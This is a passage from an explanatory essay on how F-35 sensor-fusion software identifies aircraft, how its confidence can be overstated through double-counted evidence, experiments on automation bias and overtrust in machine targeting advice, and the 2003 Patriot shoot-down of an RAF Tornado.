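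To build this picture, the software first works out which object each new measurement came from, a step called data association. It either adds the measurement to an existing track or starts a new one. Suppose the software predicts that a track will be at a certain point, and a measurement arrives half a mile away. If the track's position is uncertain by a mile, the measurement probably belongs to that track. If the position is uncertain by only a hundred yards, the measurement more likely came from a second aircraft.

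Lockheed Martin's engineers found this difficult because the datalinks bring in so many reports of the same objects that one aircraft could appear as two. They spent the last few software builds of the development phase reducing the clutter. The opposite error, mixing signals from two aircraft in one track, is worse for identification. If an enemy fighter and an airliner lie in nearly the same direction, the software could assign the fighter's radar signal to the airliner's track. Every later step might then work as designed but use evidence about the wrong aircraft.

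Next, the software updates its estimates of the object's motion and identity. The motion estimate covers position, velocity and sometimes acceleration, with a covariance, a set of numbers describing how large the errors are likely to be. The identity estimate covers affiliation (whose side the object is on), class and type, with a level of confidence. Aviation Today reports that the system gives its confidence in each determination as a percentage.

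About once a second, the software ranks the tracks by priority and checks whether each is accurate and complete enough. If a track falls short, the software sends a request to a scheduling program, which picks a sensor and a mode to collect the data it needs while leaving some capacity to search for new objects. If the infrared cameras have found a contact, for example, the scheduler may have the radar measure its distance. The new measurement then goes through the same steps.

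In an older fighter, a pilot who had doubts about a contact chose what to look at next. In the F-35, the software usually makes that choice, and it prioritizes nearby contacts because the pilot will have to act on them soonest. Pilots can still request specific information or direct attention to a particular target, according to Aviation Today, but they have little reason to do so when a contact has a complete track and a high confidence level.

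Information from other aircraft can also create what Frey called "rumors". If one jet reports a contact as hostile and a second jet repeats this as its own finding, the first might treat the repetition as confirmation. To prevent this, each F-35 sends out only what its own sensors have measured (Tier 1 data), not the combined picture that includes other aircraft's reports (Tier 3). Frey said that missiles fired blind, using shared target data, had succeeded in tests. A pilot who takes such a shot depends entirely on what others have measured.

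Mitchell and Schuck (2024), who both work for Lockheed Martin, write in *An Open Architecture for Data Fusion* that every practical fusion engine needs tuning to a particular application before it performs acceptably with real data. The people who tuned the software may not have had in mind a wartime patrol beside a civilian air route.

### The ROE assistant

The identification software also evaluates what *F-35 Mission Systems Design, Development and Verification* calls the ROE (rules of engagement) assistant. According to the paper's one sentence on it, the pilot can program a rule, and the software determines when "the sensing states and confidences have been met for declaration". The result becomes part of the track, alongside its motion and identity.

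A rule might require that at least two kinds of sensor have contributed, that the contact has not answered as a friend, and that the software is at least 95 percent confident the contact is an enemy type. These conditions are invented to illustrate the process. In the engagement off the coast, the contact might have met the first two at 55 miles and the third at 45. The software would then record that the conditions for declaration had been met, which may be why the yellow square turned red. The engineers don't explain whether meeting the rule changes the symbol automatically or only advises the pilot that a declaration is now possible.

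A pilot who sets the rule before take-off chooses in advance how much evidence is enough, much like the pilot who plans at the briefing when to fire. But if the pilot loads the squadron's standard rule without asking whether 95 percent is enough near a civilian air route, whoever wrote the rule has made the choice.

The rule also depends on the software's confidence being accurate. If the software is right in only 85 of every 100 cases it rates at 95 percent, the contact will pass the test on weaker evidence than the pilot intended. The pilot could demand 99 percent instead, but would still need to know how often the software is right at that level.

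### The matrix of required evidence

Crews receive their own list of the combinations of information that meet the standard of evidence in the rules of engagement. Cochran (2021), in *Employment Considerations for 5th Generation Systems*, calls this list the "PID matrix" (PID stands for positive identification). Cochran, a US Navy pilot then working at a NATO air power centre, quotes the standard that coalition forces used in Iraq in 2003, a "reasonable certainty that the proposed target is a legitimate military target".

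A matrix often applies to only one theatre because it reflects the local politics, the equipment on both sides and a nation's tactics. For the patrol off the coast, one line might let crews identify a contact as an enemy if it comes from an enemy airfield, gives no friendly reply and uses a radar fitted only to enemy fighters. Another might require only a visual sighting. Cochran notes that a typical matrix sets a higher standard than the reasonable belief required by law. It is meant to prevent attacks on friends, neutrals and civilians while letting crews act decisively.

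Crews can satisfy the matrix electronically in two ways, depending on what the rules of engagement allow. In manual electronic identification, the pilot compares computer-generated data, such as the type of radar a contact is using, with the matrix. In autonomous electronic identification, the computer analyses the data and gives the pilot the contact's identity. The manufacturer programs the algorithms, or in some cases the operator does. The ROE assistant seems to follow the second arrangement, at least for the rule on when the evidence is sufficient.

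Even a pilot who identifies a contact manually relies on a computer to recognise the contact's radar. But the pilot still sees the separate pieces of evidence, as in an older fighter, such as a radar signal that suggests a fighter and a transponder reply that suggests an airliner. In autonomous identification, the software may resolve such a conflict before the pilot learns of it.

Cochran regards autonomous identification as a major advantage of aircraft like the F-35. Combining different kinds of signature raises confidence and reduces the pilot's workload, and in some situations an electronic identification is reliable enough to meet the standard by itself. Crews may also be able to declare objects hostile that they previously couldn't identify at all. This is a military gain, but it makes checking harder, because if no other aircraft in the area could have identified the object, none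 can confirm the F-35's identification.

Nations keep the actual confidence levels secret, so coalition partners may not learn how far to trust an F-35's label. Cochran describes the "red-card holders" in NATO operations, national officers who can veto the use of their country's aircraft and are likely to ask how an F-35 arrived at its information. If nobody is allowed to tell them, Cochran expects them to restrict what their aircraft do.

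### The library behind the label

Many electronic identifications depend on a library of known emitters in the mission data file, which specialists prepare before the flight from several kinds of intelligence. When the electronic warfare system receives a radar signal, it measures the pulses and compares them with the library. The file also helps schedule the system's scans, so it affects which signals the aircraft looks for as well as how it interprets them.

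Laboratory staff on the ground, not the pilot, build and test this file. In its report for fiscal year 2017, DOT&E found that the laboratory needed several key hardware upgrades to develop the files efficiently and to verify how well the aircraft could detect, identify and locate signals in realistic combat scenarios.

A library entry can be wrong even if everyone who worked on it was careful. An intelligence service may have recorded an enemy radar only in its peacetime settings, or the entry may allow such a wide range of pulse patterns that it also matches a civilian radar. In either case, the electronic warfare system would compare the signal with the library correctly and still return the wrong answer.

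Public test reports don't give the rate at which the F-35 misidentifies contacts, though they describe other faults. According to *F-35 Still Failing to Impress*, published by the Project on Government Oversight, developmental testers had to intervene in 11 of 12 early weapon tests, for example to help the aircraft acquire and identify the target. The organisation is a Washington watchdog and a frequent critic of the programme. The tests used an early version of the software, so they are poor evidence about today's aircraft.

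The same organisation later used freedom of information law to obtain the Pentagon's main test report on the F-35 (Bloomberg Law, *Declassified F-35 Report Details Reliability and Security Woes*, 2024). In that report, DOT&E (2024) describes a survey that asked pilots after simulator missions to rate combat identification from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 6 (completely acceptable). Pilots returned 337 sets of answers to the group of questions that included this one, but the public copy has the ratings blacked out.

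Even the full ratings would not show whether the identifications were correct. DOT&E cautions that the survey records pilots' perceptions and does not assess the aircraft's performance. A pilot might give a high rating to a display that steadily shows the wrong identity.

According to the section on anti-ship trials, the US Navy did not give the test team data on the ships' actual positions or the status of their radars, so the analysts could not accurately compare what the F-35s had perceived with what had been there. Without such data, testers can count how often the aircraft produces a result but cannot measure how often that result is correct.

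Testers also simulated enemy missiles in the flight trials. The simulation could show the pilot a radar track of a missile on the usual displays even when the F-35's radar was on standby. DOT&E concluded that this very probably made the aircraft's missile warnings look better than they would be in combat. The finding concerns warnings, not the identification of aircraft, but it shows that a track can look convincing without a real sensor measurement behind it.

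More recent problems involve software changes. In fiscal year 2025, testers filed 17 deficiency reports on 30R08, the last version planned for the older hardware. Six were in the most serious category, and many concerned functions that had worked in earlier versions. DOT&E took this as a sign of inadequate regression testing (checking that a change has not broken something else). A pilot who knows where one version tends to fail therefore can't assume that the next will fail in the same places.

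The mission systems can also become unstable in flight, forcing the pilot to reset them. DOT&E warns that this could have severe consequences in combat. The official reliability figures understate the problem because the maintenance database does not log resets automatically and pilots have tended to underreport them. The test teams found the most recent version more stable.

### Two cues, or one counted twice

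Pilots and software both gain confidence when separate pieces of evidence agree. *Bayesian Sensor Fusion for Minimum-Cost I.D. Declaration* (Ralston, 1999) gives a method for calculating how much. For each possible sensor output, Ralston divides its probability when the target is hostile by its probability when the target is friendly to get the likelihood ratio. In one of Ralston's invented examples, 90 percent of hostile aircraft and 40 percent of friendly ones fail to answer an electronic interrogation, so silence favours hostile by only 2.25 to 1.

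If the cues are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply:

Odds of hostile after both cues = prior odds × likelihood ratio of cue 1 × likelihood ratio of cue 2

Suppose that, before any identification, a contact is equally likely to be hostile or harmless, so the prior odds are 1 to 1. The aircraft then detects two independent cues, each nine times as likely to come from a hostile contact as from a harmless one. The odds that the contact is hostile become 1 × 9 × 9, or 81 to 1, which is a probability of 81/82, or 98.8 percent.

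Now suppose that the cues come from two F-35s. Each receives the contact's radar signal through its own antennas and matches it to an enemy fighter. Both jets use the same mission data file, and its entry for that fighter's radar is so broad that it also fits the radar on some airliners. If one jet mistakes an airliner for the fighter, so will the other. The second match therefore adds no evidence, and the correct odds are 9 to 1, a 90 percent chance that the contact is the fighter. Counting the match twice makes the chance of error look like 1.2 percent when it is 10 percent.

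The 90 percent figure holds only if the 9-to-1 ratio already allows for the chance of a faulty entry. If a specialist found that the entry matched airliners as readily as enemy fighters, the ratio would fall to 1 to 1 and the probability would return to 50 percent, no matter how many F-35s reported the match.

The prior odds matter too. Ralston works through cases in which 90 or 99 percent of the unknown aircraft are friendly. With the two cues from the example, the results are:

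| Hostile share of contacts beforehand | If the two cues are independent | If they repeat the same evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98.8% | 90% |
| 10% | 90% | 50% |
| 1% | 45% | 8% |

In the middle row, a pilot who believes the contact is 90 percent likely to be hostile would be firing when the actual probability is 50 percent. The same two matches might therefore justify much less confidence near a busy civilian air route than over an enemy base.

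Ralston also accounts for how bad each kind of mistake would be, which commanders have to judge. If wrongly declaring a friend hostile is 20 times as bad as failing to declare a real enemy, a hostile declaration makes sense only when the odds that the contact is hostile exceed 20 to 1. Starting from even prior odds, counting one piece of evidence twice would turn odds of 9 to 1 into 81 to 1, which would change the recommended action as well as the stated confidence.

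The F-35's exact calculation is not public, so nobody outside the programme can tell whether its software would make this error. The Lockheed Martin engineers recognise the principle, since they write that better confidence requires combining "independent measurements". Ralston warned that information on a command network may come partly from earlier attempts at electronic identification, and so may be correlated with what a local sensor reports. Sending only Tier 1 data prevents one jet from repeating another's conclusion. It doesn't solve the problem in this example, because each jet took its own measurement of the signal and the error occurred only in the lookup.

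The pilot probably couldn't tell from the display whether the probability was 90 or 98.8 percent. The colours Skaff describes show the contact's status, and a red diamond would look the same in either case. Published accounts don't make clear whether the pilot can see the percentage. Even if the pilot can, software that treated the cues as independent would show 98.8 percent in both cases.

A list of the contributing sensors would help only partly, since it would show two real receivers that did agree. Asking the other F-35 pilot would not help, because both pilots are looking at a match from the same library. The pilot would need evidence that doesn't depend on the library entry, such as an infrared image sharp enough to show the aircraft's shape, or word from a controller who knows that an airliner is due at that place and time.

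### Project Overwatch

Lockheed Martin has begun testing AI on the same problem of ambiguous emitters. The Nevada flight mentioned earlier, in which a model put its own identification on the pilot's display, was part of the company's Project Overwatch. Trimble's *Lockheed Martin Demonstrates AI-Trained Fix For F-35 Combat ID* describes the flight as a company-led demonstration in which the fusion system had to handle confusing inputs. Lockheed Martin, which built and trained the model, says the model also reduced the time pilots needed to decide.

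Engineers then used an automated tool to label new emitters, retrained the model within minutes to recognise the new class, and reloaded it for the next flight, all in one mission planning cycle. In a war, an enemy may switch on a radar that no library contains. Crews who meet it in the morning could have a model that recognises it on their next flight.

If the tool or the people using it mislabel a new signal, the retrained model learns the error, and every jet that loads the update will share it. Retraining may also make the model worse at recognising emitters it already knew. Testing for that takes time, and the problems with version 30R08 show that new software can break functions that used to work. Whether a state must review such a weapon again after each retraining is a question for lawyers.

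Lockheed Martin calls the model's identification "independent" but does not explain in what sense. The model may produce its answer separately from the existing identification software and still use the same measurements or intelligence. If so, their agreement would be weaker evidence than it seems. The company has not explained how the display handles their disagreements, or whether the pilot can see which one produced a label.

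The company's announcement doesn't give error rates, the number of emitters and test cases, the kinds of mistakes the model made, or its performance on signals unlike those in its training data. The most useful disclosure would be a table like Ralston's, which gives the probability of each label for each true type of aircraft. Testers could use it to calculate the likelihood ratio for the model's label. Without that ratio, a pilot knows that the AI has labeled a contact hostile but doesn't know how much weight to give that label.

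The AI model is not yet standard equipment. Lockheed Martin plans to expand the model's training to make it more reliable and accurate, and says the results will inform "potential integration pathways".

### What the pilot can still check, change or refuse

The pilot of an F-35 still has several ways to influence an identification or act against it:

- Before the flight, the pilot can change the ROE assistant's rule, for example by demanding higher confidence near a civilian air route. The pilot can't rewrite the library or correct the way the software calculates confidence.
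- In flight, the pilot can ask the software to concentrate on a particular contact or seek particular information about it. This helps when the evidence is incomplete, but more measurements of the same signal won't reveal a faulty library entry.
- The pilot can steer the infrared targeting camera by hand, although the software normally points it. At close enough range, the image gives evidence about the contact's shape that doesn't depend on its radar signal.
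- The pilot may be able to look at one sensor at a time. SLDinfo reported in 2012 that engineers had added a control that lets only a selected sensor's track come through. They built it so that test pilots could verify individual sensors, and it is unclear whether squadron pilots have it or would use it in combat. It could expose a conflict that fusion had hidden, but two sensors that relied on the same wrong entry would agree even when viewed separately.
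- The pilot can question a controller or another crew. Their answer is most useful if they have different sensors and a different library. Other F-35 pilots are a weak check, because fusion is meant to give them all the same picture.
- If the mission systems become unstable, the pilot can reset them, at the cost of time and information during a fight. But software that misidentifies an aircraft may be running normally, so the pilot would have no reason to try a reset.
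- The pilot can move closer for a better look, wait for more evidence, or turn away.
- The pilot can refuse to fire. No confidence percentage or completed rule launches the missile, and the pilot needs no proof that the software is wrong in order to hold fire. In the invented engagement, though, the pilot has about 20 seconds in which to find a reason.

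## Experiments on how people treat machine recommendations

A pilot's power to refuse a recommendation to fire protects an airliner only if the pilot refuses when the software is wrong. Since the 1990s, psychologists have tested how people handle automated advice, at first in simulated cockpits and more recently in simulated targeting tasks with students, cadets and members of the public.

People can rely on a machine's advice too much or too little. Automation bias can lead a person to follow wrong advice (a commission error) or to overlook a problem because the machine gave no alert (an omission error). In the invented engagement, a pilot who fires at an airliner because its symbol is red makes a commission error, and one who ignores an enemy fighter because the software still shows a yellow square makes an omission error. People also reject advice they should have taken, which is under-reliance.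 Many researchers call this algorithm aversion when the advice comes from a computer.

### How much reliance is right

Following a machine is not a mistake in itself, so an experimenter needs a standard for how much weight its advice deserves. Douer and Meyer take theirs from signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how to classify ambiguous evidence. A person asks how probable their own evidence would be if the contact were hostile, and divides this by how probable it would be if the contact were harmless. The person should call the contact hostile when the result exceeds a threshold:

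Threshold = [(1 − p) / p] × [cost of attacking a harmless contact / cost of missing a hostile one]

Here p is the probability that the contact is hostile once the machine has given its answer, but before the person adds anything.

If red diamonds are right 90 percent of the time and the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 1/9. The pilot should then accept the label unless his or her own evidence favours "harmless" by more than nine to one, so a vague sense that something looks odd would not be enough to reject it. If a mistaken attack is instead 20 times as bad as missing an enemy, as in the earlier example, the threshold rises to 20/9, or about 2.2. The pilot then needs separate evidence that favours "enemy" by more than 2.2 to 1. A pilot with no separate evidence has a ratio of 1 and should hold fire.

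In several of the experiments below, the advice was wrong half the time by design, so it carried no information and participants would have done best to ignore it. But they had no way of knowing this, and those who followed the advice may have misjudged the machine without being careless.

### Pilots and students in simulated cockpits

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, had pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens replace most of the dials, fly simulated flights with opportunities for both kinds of error. Varying how accountable the pilots were held for their performance made no significant difference. But pilots who said afterwards that they felt accountable, both for their performance and for how they used the automation, were more likely to check it against other cues and made fewer errors.

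The second result came from an analysis after the fact, and careful pilots may be the kind of people who feel accountable. Still, the contrast suggests that telling pilots they are responsible may not make them check more. That is relevant to the assurance, in The Jerusalem Post's report on the Nevada flight, that the pilot will carry full responsibility for the final decision.

Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots who described how they had reached a decision were likely to "remember" cues they expected but that had not been present. A pilot asked after a shoot-down what the display showed could therefore sincerely give a false answer. For the same reason, pilots' accounts are poor evidence of whether they checked an identification or only accepted it.

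People can perform worse with an automated aid than without one. Skitka, Mosier and a NASA colleague, Mark Burdick, had 80 student volunteers fly a basic flight simulator, half with an aid and half by the instruments alone. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the response rate of the students with the aid was far lower than that of the students without it. A likely reason is that the aided students watched the instruments less closely.

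Professional experience doesn't reliably prevent automation bias. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites Mosier's 1998 study, which found that experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones. Long service with automation that seldom fails may teach people that checking is wasted effort. The same article cites research on reading mammograms in which less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow an AI system, so the effect of experience seems to depend on the task and the kind of error.

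### Identifying aircraft with an adviser

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, on a task closer to combat identification. Participants learned to tell their own side's aircraft from an adversary's by the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten more aircraft. Part of each aircraft was hidden, and participants had either 10 or 7 seconds to judge it.

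An adviser then usually offered an identification, and the person could keep or change their original answer. The experiment randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether the instructions described it as extensively tested or still in testing, and whether its identification was correct.

Participants changed their answer after 23 percent of the recommendations. Those who had got every practice round right changed their answer after 18 percent of the AI's recommendations, while those who had got none right did so after more than 25 percent. This is roughly sensible, since people who are bad at a task have more reason to take advice. Many participants were bad at this one, and on average they got 53 percent of the practice rounds right, barely better than guessing.

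In May 2025 two of the same researchers and a colleague gave the test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares them with 702 people from the earlier sample who had attended university and were 25 or younger. The main comparison covers the easier rounds, in which participants could confirm the right answer by matching the aircraft to a guide.

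When the AI's advice was wrong, the cadets changed their answer to match it in about 8 percent of cases, and the young members of the public did so in about 18 percent. These are predictions from a statistical model that adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, knowledge of AI and attitudes toward it. The raw rates in the paper, 3.9 and 9.0 percent, are about half as large, apparently because they also count rounds in which the advice was right.

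Kahn and colleagues report that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias, with cadets rejecting correct advice in 44.4 percent of rounds and the public in 45.1 percent. These figures are hard to accept as rates of rejection. The cadets' figure comes from 229 cases in 516 rounds. Chance decided whether the advice was right, so only about half of those rounds, or 258, would have contained correct advice, and the cadets would have had to reject almost nine in ten correct recommendations.

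A likelier explanation is that the count includes rounds in which the cadet's first answer was right and there was no reason to change it. The researchers acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer. Their evidence that cadets resist wrong advice better than the public does is therefore stronger than their evidence that cadets refuse good advice.

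### Reversing a simulated strike

People deferred to the machine much more often in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). The participants acted as operators of an armed drone that visited 12 destinations. At each one they saw eight aerial photographs in succession, for 0.65 seconds each, and every photograph had a symbol that meant either "enemy" or "civilian ally". One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried.

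A robot then gave its own answer, which contradicted the participant's at half the destinations regardless of who was right. The participant identified the target again and then chose whether to fire a missile. To make participants take the task seriously, the researchers had shown them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction from a drone strike.

The first experiment used 135 students in a laboratory and the second 423 adults online.

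| | Students | Online participants |
|---|---|---|
| First identification correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Identification reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final identification correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Identification kept when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |

When the robot contradicted them, the online participants' final answers were less accurate than chance. People in both experiments reversed a wrong answer more readily than a right one, but this tendency was too weak to offset the influence of a robot whose advice contained no information about the right answer.

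When the robot agreed with people, their confidence also rose by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, even though its agreement was random. A pilot who suspects that a contact is an enemy and then sees the symbol turn red may gain confidence in the same way.

Participants were more willing to abandon an identification of "enemy" than one of "civilian". Holbrook and colleagues suggest that in real decisions, bad advice to harm may sway people less than bad advice to refrain. This is mildly reassuring about mistaken attacks, but a fighter pilot who wrongly holds fire may be killed.

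"Overtrust" fairly describes the outcome, but the participants' reasoning was not absurd. They had only a fleeting memory to rely on, and nobody told them after each round who had been right. The online participants rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9, so it made sense for them to defer. But they had little basis for rating the robot so highly, because it had introduced itself as fallible and had never shown that it could do the task.

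### When people ignore or undervalue the machine

Other experiments found that machine advice had little effect. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment with vision AI, software that finds objects in a video and labels them on the screen. According to the Australian Army Research Centre, the participants, who included trainee officers, sat at a screen that imitated the controls of a remote weapon. They watched recorded scenes with soldiers, vehicles and other objects and chose whether to shoot, with or without the AI's labels.

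The labels made no significant difference in simple scenes where people trusted their own eyes. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues conclude that some of the worry about such systems may be premature and some of the optimism unfounded. Both conclusions are reasonable for a person who can see the target, because a label such as "vehicle" or "person" adds little to the picture. But at 40 miles, the label may be most of the information a pilot has about the target.

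Experts can also give a machine's advice too little weight. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, ran an experiment with professional radiologists. Giving them an AI's predictions did not improve their performance on average, but giving them more information about each case's context did. The radiologists undervalued the AI's predictions and treated them as independent of their own information.

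The second mistake is counting a cue twice, as described earlier. A pilot could make both mistakes, dismissing a correct label when it conflicts with a first impression and becoming too certain when the two agree.

Fighter pilots have also distrusted automation. The F-16 has an automatic system that takes over the controls when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, credit it with saving 13 pilots, but they also cite a study in which a pilot said that pilots would probably switch it off if it made one mistake. Its designers therefore made it act only after a human pilot would already have pulled up, so that it would seldom interfere.

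That remark is only one pilot's prediction, but it fits a pattern that Hobbs and Li describe, in which people first assume that automation is perfect and then quickly lose trust once it errs. Pilots can easily tell when a ground-collision system acts without reason, but they may never learn that identification software has misidentified a contact, so their trust in that software may never be corrected in this way.

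### What changes the result

How much separate evidence a person has seems to explain a good deal of the difference between these results.

| Participants | What they could check the advice against | Effect of the machine |
|---|---|---|
| 423 online adults (Holbrook and colleagues) | A memory of a symbol seen for 0.65 seconds | Reversed 67% of the answers it contradicted |
| 135 students (Holbrook and colleagues) | The same | Reversed 58% of the answers it contradicted |
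| 702 young adults (Kahn and colleagues) | Visible features of the aircraft and a guide | Switched to match about 18% of wrong recommendations |
| 236 cadets (Kahn and colleagues) | The same | Switched to match about 8% of wrong recommendations |
| Trainee officers (Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues) | Their own view of a simple scene | No significant difference |

The percentages are not directly comparable because Holbrook's count only disagreements, while Kahn's also include wrong recommendations that matched a mistake the participant had already made. If people did as well in the easy rounds as in practice, counting only disagreements would raise the cadets' figure to about 11 percent and the young adults' to about 35 percent, but the order would stay the same. The experiments also differ in many other ways, so the table suggests an explanation but doesn't prove it.

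#### Time and workload

Harder rounds in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment made people about 3.5 percentage points more likely to switch answers after AI advice. Difficulty combined the time limit with how much of the aircraft was hidden, so the figure does not separate the effect of haste from that of poor evidence. It also does not show how people would behave if they had 20 seconds to decide while also flying an aircraft and watching for missiles.

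Hobbs and Li note that operators may rely more on automation when they have too much to do. Sensor fusion reduces the workload, but this helps pilots check the machine's recommendations only if they don't devote all the freed attention to tactics.

#### A good record

A more accurate machine can make people worse at catching its mistakes. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review in which David Lyell and Enrico Coiera reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. The total number of mistakes may still fall, because a more accurate aid gives people fewer wrong recommendations to follow.

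Suppose one aid is wrong in 20 of 100 cases and its users catch half of the errors, while another is wrong in 2 of 100 and its users catch none. If the users approve all the correct advice, the first aid leads to 10 wrong decisions and the second to 2. A commander would choose the second aid, even though its users approve everything it recommends.

#### What people hear about testing

The West Point cadets switched nearly twice as often when they were told that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" as when they were told it was unfinished. Among the matched members of the public, the description made almost no difference. In the full sample of 9,000, it had a small effect, mainly on people who already trusted AI more than average.

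Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' behaviour as a sign of well-calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches a system's real accuracy. Giving more weight to a tested system was reasonable, but the experimenters had made the tested adviser wrong just as often as the untested one. The cadets responded to a claim about reliability that was false in this setting and which they could not check. A squadron told that its software has passed extensive tests is in a similar position, especially if the tests did not cover the conditions of the coming flight.

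#### Knowing something about AI

Horowitz and Kahn also measured each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it. People with the least background switched after about 20 percent of the AI's recommendations, those with a moderate amount after 25 percent, and those with the most after 16 percent. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how much they understand.

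Switching is an imperfect measure because half the recommendations were right, so some switches corrected a mistake. Still, the curve suggests that a short introduction to AI could make people trust it more without making them better at spotting its errors. The cadets had more background than the public and were more doubtful about AI's accuracy, but the experiment can't show whether their education caused the difference or, if it did, which part was responsible.

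### Showing evidence instead of a verdict

A display could show the pilot the grounds for an identification instead of only a red diamond, but extra explanation does not always help. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review that found the best designs make users engage critically with an output and verify it independently. Explanations that were too simple or too demanding could make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who knew little about AI. Hobbs and Li likewise warn that an explanation can distract operators or cause overtrust.

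A plain display does not remove the problem either. Some of Holbrook's online participants worked with a lifelike robot that talked and gestured, while others saw only a text box with the machine's answer. Participants reversed 67.9 percent of the identifications that the robot contradicted and 65.1 percent of those that the text box contradicted. The small gap suggests that people were responding mainly to the disagreement itself.

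As one remedy, Holbrook and colleagues suggest requiring time to deliberate before the recommendation appears, or showing it only on request. They cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which such measures, known as cognitive forcing functions, reduced overtrust.

In their own experiment and the two on aircraft identification, participants gave an answer before seeing the machine's, which is part of this remedy. An F-35 pilot normally sees the software's label from the start and may never form a separate opinion. People who have committed to an answer have a reason to defend it, so these experiments may underestimate how often someone in the pilot's position would accept a wrong label.

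Engineers could in principle hide the colour until the pilot had looked at the evidence and entered a judgement. When the pilot has 20 seconds to act, this would use up time needed for the controller's reply. It would also help little if the evidence on the screen came from the same faulty library entry as the label. It might work better for contacts that appear well before the pilot has to choose.

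### How far the results apply to fighter pilots

Horowitz and Kahn defended testing the general public by arguing that there was no reason to expect military personnel to do the identification task differently. The later comparison with West Point cadets gives a reason to expect a difference, since the cadets switched to wrong advice less than half as often as the matched public. The cadets also got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, compared with 52 percent for the matched public.

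However, the two groups differed in more than military training. The public sample came from nine countries, took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets, and had a larger share of women. The cadets volunteered for a small amount of course credit, and fewer than half of those invited completed the survey. These differences make it unsafe to attribute the gap between 8 and 18 percent to military education.

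Experiments on laypeople and students can still show that certain errors are possible and what tends to make them more common. An error that appears among students, cadets and professional radiologists is unlikely to disappear in a cockpit, but it may be more or less common there. Fighter pilots know their sensors, train on real failures and have seen how their own displays behave, which should help them avoid such errors. They also work with far more accurate systems than the ones in these experiments, have less separate evidence about a distant contact, and can die if they wrongly reject a warning, which should make them more likely to accept a wrong recommendation. We therefore cannot calculate a rate for pilots from the 8 percent found among cadets.

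A further limitation is that participants made few decisions, 12 each in Holbrook's experiment and 10 in Horowitz and Kahn's. Software that is wrong in 2 percent of cases makes on average one error in 50 recommendations, and a pilot may use it for months before seeing the first. A test with 10 rounds and an adviser that is wrong half the time cannot show whether a pilot who has accepted 300 correct labels would still examine the next one.

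The West Point experiment also measured only commission errors, in which people follow wrong advice. Participants could change an answer only after receiving advice, so the researchers could not see what people miss when the machine gives none. In air combat, a test for such omissions would check whether pilots notice an enemy that the software has left marked as unknown, or an airliner that has strayed into a group of tracks already marked hostile.

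None of these experiments measured how often trained fighter pilots approve correct and wrong identifications from a fused display, at a realistic error rate and while facing a realistic threat. They therefore don't provide the two approval rates needed to calculate a pilot's responsiveness. They also didn't separate accepting an identification from deciding to attack, as the invented engagement does. Holbrook's experiment came closest, because participants made the two choices one after the other, but the rules of the task gave them little reason to spare a target they had identified as an enemy.

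## Shoot-downs in which a human made the final decision

Real shoot-downs involved a realistic threat and trained crews, which the experiments lacked. Most of the well-documented cases come from ground batteries and ships, where several people share the work that an F-35 pilot does alone. Investigators reconstructed what the displays showed, which checks the crew could have made and how much time they had.

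### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

The Patriot is a US Army air defence system whose radar and computer track and classify aircraft and missiles. Early on 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado over Kuwait as it returned from a mission in Iraq, killing both crew. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF's Board of Inquiry.

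The Tornado had just begun its descent at about 18,000 feet when the Patriot crew's display marked it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading straight at them. The crew interrogated the track electronically and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed. FlightGlobal, citing a separate US Central Command report, adds that the operators were newly trained and were monitoring up to 50 tracks. The same unit had successfully engaged an Iraqi ballistic missile the day before, which probably strengthened their trust in the system.

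The computer had applied its criteria correctly, but they were too broad. They covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and a Tornado descending to land also met them. The Board thought the criteria should have reflected the weapons Iraq was known to have.

The failed interrogation should have added little to the crew's confidence. The computer had already treated the lack of a reply as one sign of a hostile missile, so the crew were largely repeating a test that had helped to produce the symbol. This is the double counting described earlier. The Board concluded that the Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably in its power supply, which the cockpit did not display. The battery also lacked the codes for a simpler, unencrypted type of interrogation that all coalition aircraft used. The Board listed the missing codes as a contributory factor, although a power failure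 might have prevented both kinds of reply.

Asking someone else would have been a better check, but the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the crew could reach their headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. The Board thought that a wider picture of the airspace would probably have led the crew to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. Waiting would probably have helped too, because the computer would have reclassified the track as the Tornado's flight path changed, but it could have killed the crew if the missile had been real. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not focused on identifying false alarms.

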